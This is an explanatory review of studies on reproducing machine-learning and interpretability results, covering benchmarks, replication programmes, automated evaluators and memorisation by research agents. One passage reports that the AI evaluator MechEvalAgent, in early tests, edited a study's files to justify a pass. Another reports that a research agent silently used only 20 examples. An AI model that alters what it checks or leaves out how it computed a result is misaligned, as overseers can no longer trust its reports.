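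Of the biomedical notebooks that ran, 73% gave identical results. The main obstacle was getting the code to run. Some of the mismatches may be harmless. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reviews earlier work that traced differences to randomness, changes in how software draws plots, and the order of cells.

### Repairing the code and writing a guide

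Researchers can give people or AI agents different materials for the same paper, rather than comparing different papers. Wang, Meng and colleagues did this in *ReproBridge* (November 2026). They randomly sampled 50 papers with code from ICML 2026 and kept 36, excluding those with missing materials, very high computing needs or a dependence on closed models. They took 1,463 results from the papers' main tables.

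Five people tried to obtain each result, working on separate servers from the same version of the released code. They could use coding agents but had to inspect the scripts themselves. If the code contradicted the paper, they followed the paper, so some of the work involved more than rerunning the code.

Wang, Meng and colleagues then checked whether the published number was compatible with the five new ones. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean of the five and $s$ for their standard deviation, the number had to lie within

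$$\bar{x} \pm \max\left(2.78\,s\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}},\;\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right).$$

The first term gives the range where a sixth score should fall 95% of the time, if the scores are normally distributed. The second allows a difference of at least 1%. If the five people got accuracies of 79, 80, 80, 80 and 81, any published accuracy from 77.85 to 82.15 would count as compatible.

| Outcome | Results | Share |
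|---|---|---|
| Compatible, and the five scores were close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Compatible, but the five scores varied by more than 10% | 328 | 22.4% |
| Ran, but gave incompatible numbers | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing materials, dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Needed too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The first two rows make up the 70.3% that the study counts as compatible. Among the results that people could run, 85% were compatible. The second row is weaker evidence than the first because widely scattered scores produce a wide interval, which is easier to match.

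Next, Claude Opus 5 prepared a package for each paper, with four parts:

- repaired code, including pieces the authors had left out
- a setup that installs the right software and data
- launchers, which are scripts that run a particular experiment
- a written guide, which explains the settings, how the output becomes the published number, and how to resolve each ambiguity

Four models then tried to obtain the 1,029 compatible results in fresh sessions. They had the paper and either the original code or the package. A separate AI auditor rejected numbers that an agent had copied or computed in the wrong way.

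| Model | Success with original code | Success with the package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |
| Mean | 76.4% | 92.6% |

The models that did worst with the original code gained the most, which suggests that a strong agent can work out many missing details itself. But the benchmark kept only results that people had already reproduced. If every excluded result counted as a failure, the averages would be about 54% with the original code and 65% with the package.

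Wang, Meng and colleagues tested which parts of the package mattered by removing one part at a time, along with any description of it elsewhere in the package. Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 287 results from 12 of the papers under each condition.

| Materials, in addition to the paper | Success | Loss from the full package |
|---|---|---|
| Full package | 93.0% | |
| Without the repaired code | 87.8% | 5.2 points |
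| Without the environment setup | 88.5% | 4.5 points |
| Without the written guide | 89.2% | 3.8 points |
| Without the launchers | 89.9% | 3.1 points |
| Code, scripts and logs from an earlier agent's attempt | 81.2% | 11.8 points |
| Original code only | 73.9% | 19.1 points |

Every part seems to help, but the ranking of the four parts is uncertain because the largest and smallest losses differ by only six results and the researchers ran each condition once. The guide still added almost four points when an agent already had working code and the paper.

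A guide can supply details that a paper leaves out. One paper on interpretable models measures how far each formula that a model has learned is from the correct one, but doesn't say how to combine the distances for its four formulas. Claude Sonnet 5 added them up and got 60, while the published figure was 15, their mean. One sentence in the guide, or a $\frac{1}{4}\sum$ in the paper, would have shown that the distances should be averaged.

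The package can also do harm. Across the four models, it turned 813 failures into successes and 136 successes into failures. Some of the new failures were experiments that ran out of time, but anyone who follows a guide can also repeat a wrong choice in it.

In a separate analysis, AI agents compared the papers with their code, without running the code, and recorded 238 contradictions affecting 669 different results. That is between six and seven contradictions per paper. Baumgärtner and Gurevych found about the same rate in 20 papers, although they also counted omissions. The contradictions most often concerned settings such as the learning rate, the training objective or the data. For example, one paper gives a learning rate of 0.0001, but its code uses 0.001. No person has validated the full list, and the study didn't measure how much each contradiction changes the results.

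### A small comparison within interpretability

Three of the 36 papers are clearly about interpretability: one on vision models, one on explaining individual neurons, and the one with the four formulas. In the first of three evaluations, the four models made 220 attempts to reproduce results from these three papers. They succeeded in 55% of attempts with the original code and 83% with the package. Across all 36 papers, the success rates were 76% and 93%.

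The missing details therefore seem to have mattered more for these three papers than for the average paper. But three papers is a small sample, and most of the remaining failures came from the paper on neurons. The figure for a fourth paper, on splitting a model's output into contributions from its inputs, rose only from 89% to 94%. None of these results shows whether a paper's explanation of a model is correct.

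### Agents that have to write the code themselves

AI agents make it possible to test reimplementation on many papers at once. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) asked agents to reproduce 20 ICML 2024 papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. In April 2025 the best agent, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned an average of 21.0% of the credit.

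That number is now mainly of historical interest because models have improved. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that running a test once shows only what models could do at the time. The best agent score on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from machine-learning competitions, rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% by February 2026.

In *RECLAIM*, a more recent comparison, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers and gave agents whatever the papers' authors had released.

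| Authors released | Papers | Success of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data but no code | 33 | 15% |

The pattern resembles the one that Gundersen and colleagues found and has the same weakness, which is that each row contains different papers. The difference between 27% and 15% also amounts to only four papers. The four models tested, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, were not the strongest available in 2026.

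Some of the failures were due to how the agents worked. Their most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing budget, so most stopped early. A person who reimplemented a circuit search without first checking the unablated model's logit difference would have the same trouble.

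Exact agreement is still difficult for stronger models. In *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a separate benchmark covering several scientific fields, GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 of 93 tasks. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that papers on language models and language processing were the hardest for agents, and papers on classical machine learning were the easiest. Much interpretability research is about language models, so the average for machine learning may overstate how well agents can reproduce it.

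### What a matching number is worth

These studies mostly count how often someone reproduced the published result. Neither getting the same number every time nor failing in one attempt settles whether the claim is right.

Raff argues that a paper should be reproducible without its authors' code, because code can hide a poor explanation or a mismatch between the description and the program. Gundersen and colleagues want authors to share code and data by default, but they accept much of Raff's point and warn that rerunning code without checking and understanding it may not confirm a true finding.

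To compare rerunning a paper's code with reimplementing its method, suppose that the results of 10 out of 100 papers come from a bug. A rerun works for 80% of papers, whether or not they have a bug. A reimplementation never reproduces the result of a paper with a bug, but it also fails for 30% of the sound papers because their descriptions are incomplete.

| Check | Outcome | Sound papers | Papers with a bug | Share with a bug |
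|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Same result | 72 | 8 | 10% |
| Rerun | Fails | 18 | 2 | 10% |
| Reimplementation | Same result | 63 | 0 | 0% |
| Reimplementation | Fails | 27 | 10 | 27% |

Rerunning the code gives no information about bugs here, so the probability that a paper has one stays at 10%. A successful reimplementation is strong evidence that a paper has no bug. A failed one makes a bug more likely, but nearly three-quarters of papers whose reimplementation fails still have none.

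If a reimplementation fails and nobody can see the original code, the sensible conclusion is often that the description is incomplete. Real failures seem to fit this. Raff couldn't reproduce 93 papers but rarely suspected that the results were false, and usually suspected unclear notation, missing steps or unstated settings instead.

The example overstates how well reimplementation catches bugs, because a bug doesn't always change the number that people compare. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the released code and the corrected version both came within 0.2 points of the published score, so neither a rerun nor a reimplementation from the equation would have raised suspicion. People noticed the error only when they applied many edits or looked at individual failures, and they identified it by comparing the code with the equation.

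A rerun can also help find errors. In one of the ReproBridge papers, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that used this code got a loss of 8.898, where the paper reported 2.303. With the labels repaired, it got 2.288. The rerun exposed a fault in the release because the published loss evidently didn't come from the released code.

It is most informative to reimplement the method first and read the code afterwards. If the results disagree, the code can show whether the cause is an unstated choice or a mistake. Someone whose ablation gives a different drop from the published one can find `dim=(0, 1)` in the code within minutes and ask whether the authors meant to average over positions. People who read the code first are likely to repeat the authors' choices, although this order is quicker. Raff excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded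 in reproducing it.

Reimplementing a whole paper from its description is expensive, and agents only partly solve the problem. Building the ReproBridge packages cost about $140 per paper in model fees, less than a week of a researcher's time, but those agents started from released code. Where the description has a gap, two reimplementations by the same model may also contain the same wrong guess, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

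### What each record can't reveal alone

Code lets readers check details the authors never thought to discuss, and it has the most evidence supporting its use. Gundersen and colleagues and the agents in RECLAIM both had more success when they had code. But readers can't tell from code alone whether a choice, such as averaging over padding tokens, was a mistake.

A checker needs prose that explains what the authors wanted to measure in order to decide whether a line of code is a mistake. The ReproBridge guide helped even when working code was available. But an incomplete prose description can look complete.

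Mathematics lets a reader work out consequences without running anything, for example that centring the unembedding can't change a model's predictions. For very small networks, compact proofs can guarantee a level of accuracy. But a reader who has only the equation can't tell if the program computes something else, as happened with ROME.

Raff's result on equations is not a good reason to leave them out, because it is a correlation based on every equation in a paper, whatever its purpose. Measuring the value of a definition would require giving one group a paper that includes it and another group the same paper without it. None of the studies described here did that, and none gave separate groups only the code, only the prose or only the mathematics of the same paper. ReproBridge comes closest, but its agents always had the paper, with its prose and equations. The evidence that code helps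 people recover a number is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of code, prose and mathematics as ways to check a claim.

Comparing records is also more important in interpretability than in the rest of machine learning, because errors can be harder to notice. When a classifier's code is broken, its accuracy usually falls, and a loss of 8.898 is an obvious warning. A broken ablation, like the one with padding tokens, can return a plausible number. However, interpretability researchers often work with public weights and short prompts, so rerunning an experiment can take little time and money. This lets them spend more of their effort checking whether the code measures what the paper describes.

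## Who checks interpretability claims now, and what do the checks catch?

Interpretability experiments may take few resources to rerun, but few people have a reason to rerun them. A rerun is unlikely to become a full publication, so experienced researchers tend to spend their time on other work, according to *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, a post by Second Look Research, a replication project at the University of Chicago. In 2026 that project, a workshop and a large conference each tried to change this.

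### Three programmes

BlackboxNLP ran a Reproducibility Challenge for recent papers on language processing, with a focus on interpretability. Submissions were due at the end of July. Participants could work on one or more of four themes:

- Baselines: tune the methods that a paper compares itself with, strengthen the trivial ones or add newer ones.
- Ablation: take the original code and remove parts of the method to see which of them produce the result.
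- Generalizability: try other models, tasks or software.
- Benchmarking and evaluation: apply other metrics, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice.

The organisers welcome negative results, though they describe the aim as enriching earlier work rather than questioning its validity. Studies under the ablation theme start from the original code, so their variants would inherit an error like ROME's. Moving an experiment to different software, which falls under the generalizability theme, comes closest to a reimplementation.

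NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* covers all of machine learning. It makes the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track of the 2026 conference. Papers must first pass review at the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). The track accepts both successful and failed reproductions, and it asks authors to deposit their code in an archive that gives it a permanent identifier.

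Eligible studies must concern papers published at leading machine-learning conferences or in leading journals since 2025. This excludes much of the work interpretability researchers rely on, including the ROME and IOI papers, which are older, and Anthropic's work on rhyme planning, which it published on its own website.

Second Look chooses papers by their narrative influence, how much other research depends on them, vulnerability, difficulty and recency, according to *Second Look Program Lead*, a job notice from the university's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). The 2026 pilot was a ten-week summer programme in which seven fellows aimed to replicate 10 to 15 papers on AI safety. Before it began, Second Look's founder reported in *zroe1's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that a popular paper was "mostly false" and got its good statistics from a very specific evaluation setup. The founder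 declined to name the paper, so nobody else can check that claim.

The fellows met familiar obstacles, including incomplete or unreleased code and settings that differed from the paper. Second Look plans to rerun its replications when new models come out, which it expects to cost up to $5,000 per paper. Most of the experiments it lists concern behaviour, such as whether a model's written reasoning mentions a hint it has used, and one measures activations.

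### A replication that weakened the interpretation

In a simpler experiment from the Anthropic study that injected "thoughts" into Claude, researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, or while not thinking about it. The model's activations represented the word more strongly when the instruction was to think about it. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, from the Second Look fellowship, found the same difference in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters.

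For each word, the fellowship's researchers prompted the model with "Tell me about [word]", recorded the activations just before the answer, and subtracted the average for the other words to get a concept vector. They then computed the cosine between this vector and the residual stream while the model copied the sentence. They judged whether a cosine was high by comparing it with the cosines for unrelated words. The original study had done something similar in some figures, but the researchers couldn't tell exactly which metric it had used.

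For the Gemma models, the researchers subtracted the average activation before computing the cosine, because a few entries of the residual stream are enormous and the results were very noisy without this correction. For example, if the concept vector is (0, 1) and the activation is (100, 1), the cosine is only 0.01, even though the activation contains the concept. Subtracting an average activation of (100, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the cosine becomes 1. Choosing a correction after seeing the results can bias a study, but the researchers published the results with and without it, and the other two model families didn't need it.

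The effect therefore seems robust. But it appeared even in a model with 270 million parameters and showed no clear trend with size, so the researchers doubt that it reflects awareness of internal states. They suspect a simpler mechanism, already suggested in the original study, in which the instruction marks some words as worth attending to. They didn't test that mechanism directly.

The concept-injection experiment has had more mixed results. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports trying a range of injection strengths and layers and finding no case that met the original study's strict definition of introspection. This doesn't rule out a weaker signal, such as the one other researchers measured in Qwen's logits.

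### Review after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, ACL 2026), a position paper, argues that review should continue after publication. Its opening example is the dispute over matrices and cosets, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review. It points out that useful corrections often end up in forum comments, chat servers and private messages. For instance, someone who read only the IOI circuit paper would miss a LessWrong comment reporting that a retest with a different method, causal scrubbing, recovered only fractions of the original logit difference.

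They propose that researchers post replications, negative results and unfinished experiments on a shared platform, where others could comment at any time. The community would use this evidence to write guidelines and keep revising them. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the software would lower its rating of the claims that depend on it and alert the people following those claims. A record like this might have helped the ROME correction spread.

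The platform is still a proposal, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need active users, whom they haven't yet recruited. They also worry that passing a checklist could create "a false sense of rigor". They want guidelines to set minimum requirements and be one consideration among several.

In their invented audit, a study claims to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors fix the model version, inspect the prompts, check the baselines and reproduce the main plots, and find no problems. Then they notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they instead measure the difference between the logits for "urgent" and "non urgent", several of the components have no effect or a negative one. The study would have passed a checklist that had no item on the metric.

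### An evaluator that runs the code

*The Story is Not the Science* automates part of an audit. Its evaluator, MechEvalAgent, uses Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to inspect a study's code and data alongside the written report. It answers yes-or-no questions about three criteria:

- Coherence: do the conclusions match the results, does the code follow the plan, and does the study report its uncertainty?
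- Reproducibility: does the code run and compute what it should, and does a fresh session that can't see the report get results within 5% of the original?
- Generalizability: does the finding hold on a new model and on new data, and does any new method work on a similar task?

The third criterion is lenient because the evaluator gets up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset, and one successful example is enough.

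The researchers tested MechEvalAgent on 20 studies by AI agents and ten repositories by human researchers. Ten of the AI-generated studies repeated well-known work, and the other ten explored open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The overall failure rates therefore reflect AI-generated research more than the published literature. None of the 20 AI-generated studies passed the check on statistical uncertainty, compared with six of the ten human ones.

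The circuit whose score changed from 0.66 to 0.72 when the work was repeated came from one of the AI-generated studies, on how a model completes acronyms. The score changed because the research agent had calculated the correlation on only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`) without saying so, while MechEvalAgent used the whole dataset. The human expert who assessed the study had not flagged the problem.

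One of the human repositories lacked the code for two reported analyses, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open because of a missing closing bracket. The test also included ROME's repository. Its mismatched keys aren't among the paper's published examples, although one checklist item is whether the code correctly implements the described computation.

For comparison, three of the paper's authors assessed the same 30 studies, with one person per study. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 issues they found and raised another 51 they had missed.

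The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds because most checklist items pass. MechEvalAgent missed 20 issues that the humans found and added 51 that they didn't, so if each issue is one failed item, they disagreed on 71 items. An evaluator that passed every item would have disagreed with the humans on 87, which is not much worse. The share of human-found issues that MechEvalAgent caught, 77%, is more informative.

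It is also unclear how many of the 51 additional issues matter. The human assessors gave MechEvalAgent's reasoning an average score above 4.7 out of 5, but they were judging their own system. Much of the disagreement about reproducibility came from a check for redundant code, on which the humans and MechEvalAgent agreed only 30% to 40% of the time. The paper's finding that over 90% of the studies failed on reproducibility includes failures of this kind, even though duplicated code doesn't make a result wrong.

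There is stronger evidence that running the code helps. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Both versions failed too many studies. In early tests, MechEvalAgent had the opposite weakness and sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access to them.

### When the agent already knows the answer

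Repeating a famous study is an obvious way to test an AI system that does research, because the correct answer is known. But that answer may also be in the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem on six published circuit tasks, including IOI and acronyms.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the components of each circuit and had to work out what each one does. It could patch activations, read attention patterns and write its own prompts, and did so about 14 times per component. It then grouped components with similar functions. GPT-5 matched the agent's descriptions to those in the original papers. The agent rarely agreed with the experts perfectly, but came close enough to look competitive.

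Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything. Claude listed individual heads by layer and number, with their roles. During the experiments it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original paper's terms, so reading its output would not have revealed that it already knew the circuit. On a task about which object is in which box, it guessed an algorithm similar to the published one but didn't recall the circuit itself.

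To find out whether the agent used its evidence at all, they corrupted the results it received:

$$\text{result shown} = (1 - \alpha)\,\text{original} + \alpha\,\text{shuffled}.$$

An agent working purely from memory would do equally well at any noise level $\alpha$. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so memory can't explain all of the agent's success. It may explain part of it at lower noise levels, although the agent could also have seen the real pattern through the noise.

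More freedom to experiment didn't clearly help either, since a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step scored about as well. Comparing only final answers gives an agent no credit for testing and rejecting alternatives.

The published answer can also be incomplete. Earlier work on IOI in Pythia-160M described one head as attending to the previous token. In 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label might fit IOI sentences better, but the agent's own experiments didn't show the pattern consistently. An agent that reported this would have lost marks for disagreeing with the experts.

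### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need an expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The test makes two separate exchanges. One swaps the weights that determine where each head attends (KQ), and the other swaps the weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream (OV). The distance between the heads is

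$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the exchange changes the probabilities of the next token.

A good grouping puts heads near others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$. For example, distances of 0.1 and 0.4 give 0.75. The table shows average scores for five of the tasks.

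| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent's groups, mean of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random groups on every task, which is evidence that the experts' groups reflect something in the model. Their scores were still low, and on the coloured objects task the experts did hardly better than the agent.

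Swapping weights tests which heads belong together, but not what they do. Someone could label the name movers "verb detectors" and get the same score. Two heads that barely affect the output will look interchangeable, whatever their functions. The test also doesn't rule out memorization, because an agent that recalled the published groups would get the same score as the experts. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that leaves several of these problems unsolved.

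### What a checkable report should state

The checklists of Lan and colleagues and MechEvalAgent overlap a good deal. Both check whether there is enough detail to restore the model, data and software, and whether effects are compared with a baseline. The table applies their items to one ablation of the invented head that helps a model continue "The old keys here" with "are". All the values are invented.

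| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Remove the head's information about singular and plural |
| Model | Weights and tokenizer at revision `3f9c1e2`, 32-bit numbers |
| Tensor | Output of layer 3, head 5, after multiplication by $W_O$ |
| Positions | Last token only (position 3, counting from zero), with no beginning-of-sequence token |
| Reference data | 400 four-token sentences, half singular and half plural, in `reference.csv` |
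| Replacement | Mean of the head's output at position 3 over the reference data |
| Test data | 200 other plural sentences, in `test.csv` |
| Metric and averaging | Logit of "are" minus logit of "is", averaged over the test sentences before and after ablation |
| Seeds | Seed 0 selected both sets of sentences; no other step is random |
| Software | TransformerLens 3.0 with original weights; exact versions of other packages in a lock file; code commit `a81d04b` |
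| Baseline | Mean of 2.6 without ablation; ablating any other head in the layer changes it by at most 0.3 |
| Result | Mean of 1.0 after ablation, a drop of 1.6 (95% interval 1.46 to 1.74) |
| Smallest detectable effect | 0.2 |

An entry like this takes half a page and can be kept with the code, like the written guides in ReproBridge. One seed is enough here only because the interval shows how much the result varies with the choice of test sentences. Scores for sparse autoencoder explanations would need several draws of example texts.

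Neither checklist asks for the smallest detectable effect, although a report that a head has "no effect" is hard to interpret without it. If the drop varies between sentences with a standard deviation $s$, an experiment on $n$ sentences has an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of

$$2.8 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

at the usual 5% significance level. With $s = 1$ and 200 sentences, this is 0.2. With only 20 sentences, as in the acronym study, it would be 0.63, and the experiment would miss a real drop of 0.4 more often than not.

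The same numbers show how closely a second result should match. A rerun on the same sentences should give 1.6, apart from rounding. MechEvalAgent's 5% tolerance would accept results from 1.52 to 1.68, which is looser than a rerun needs but too strict for a replication with 200 new sentences. The difference between the results from two such samples has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a sound replication would fall outside the 5% range about 42% of the time. A range of 1.4 to 1.8 would include about 95% of sound replications.
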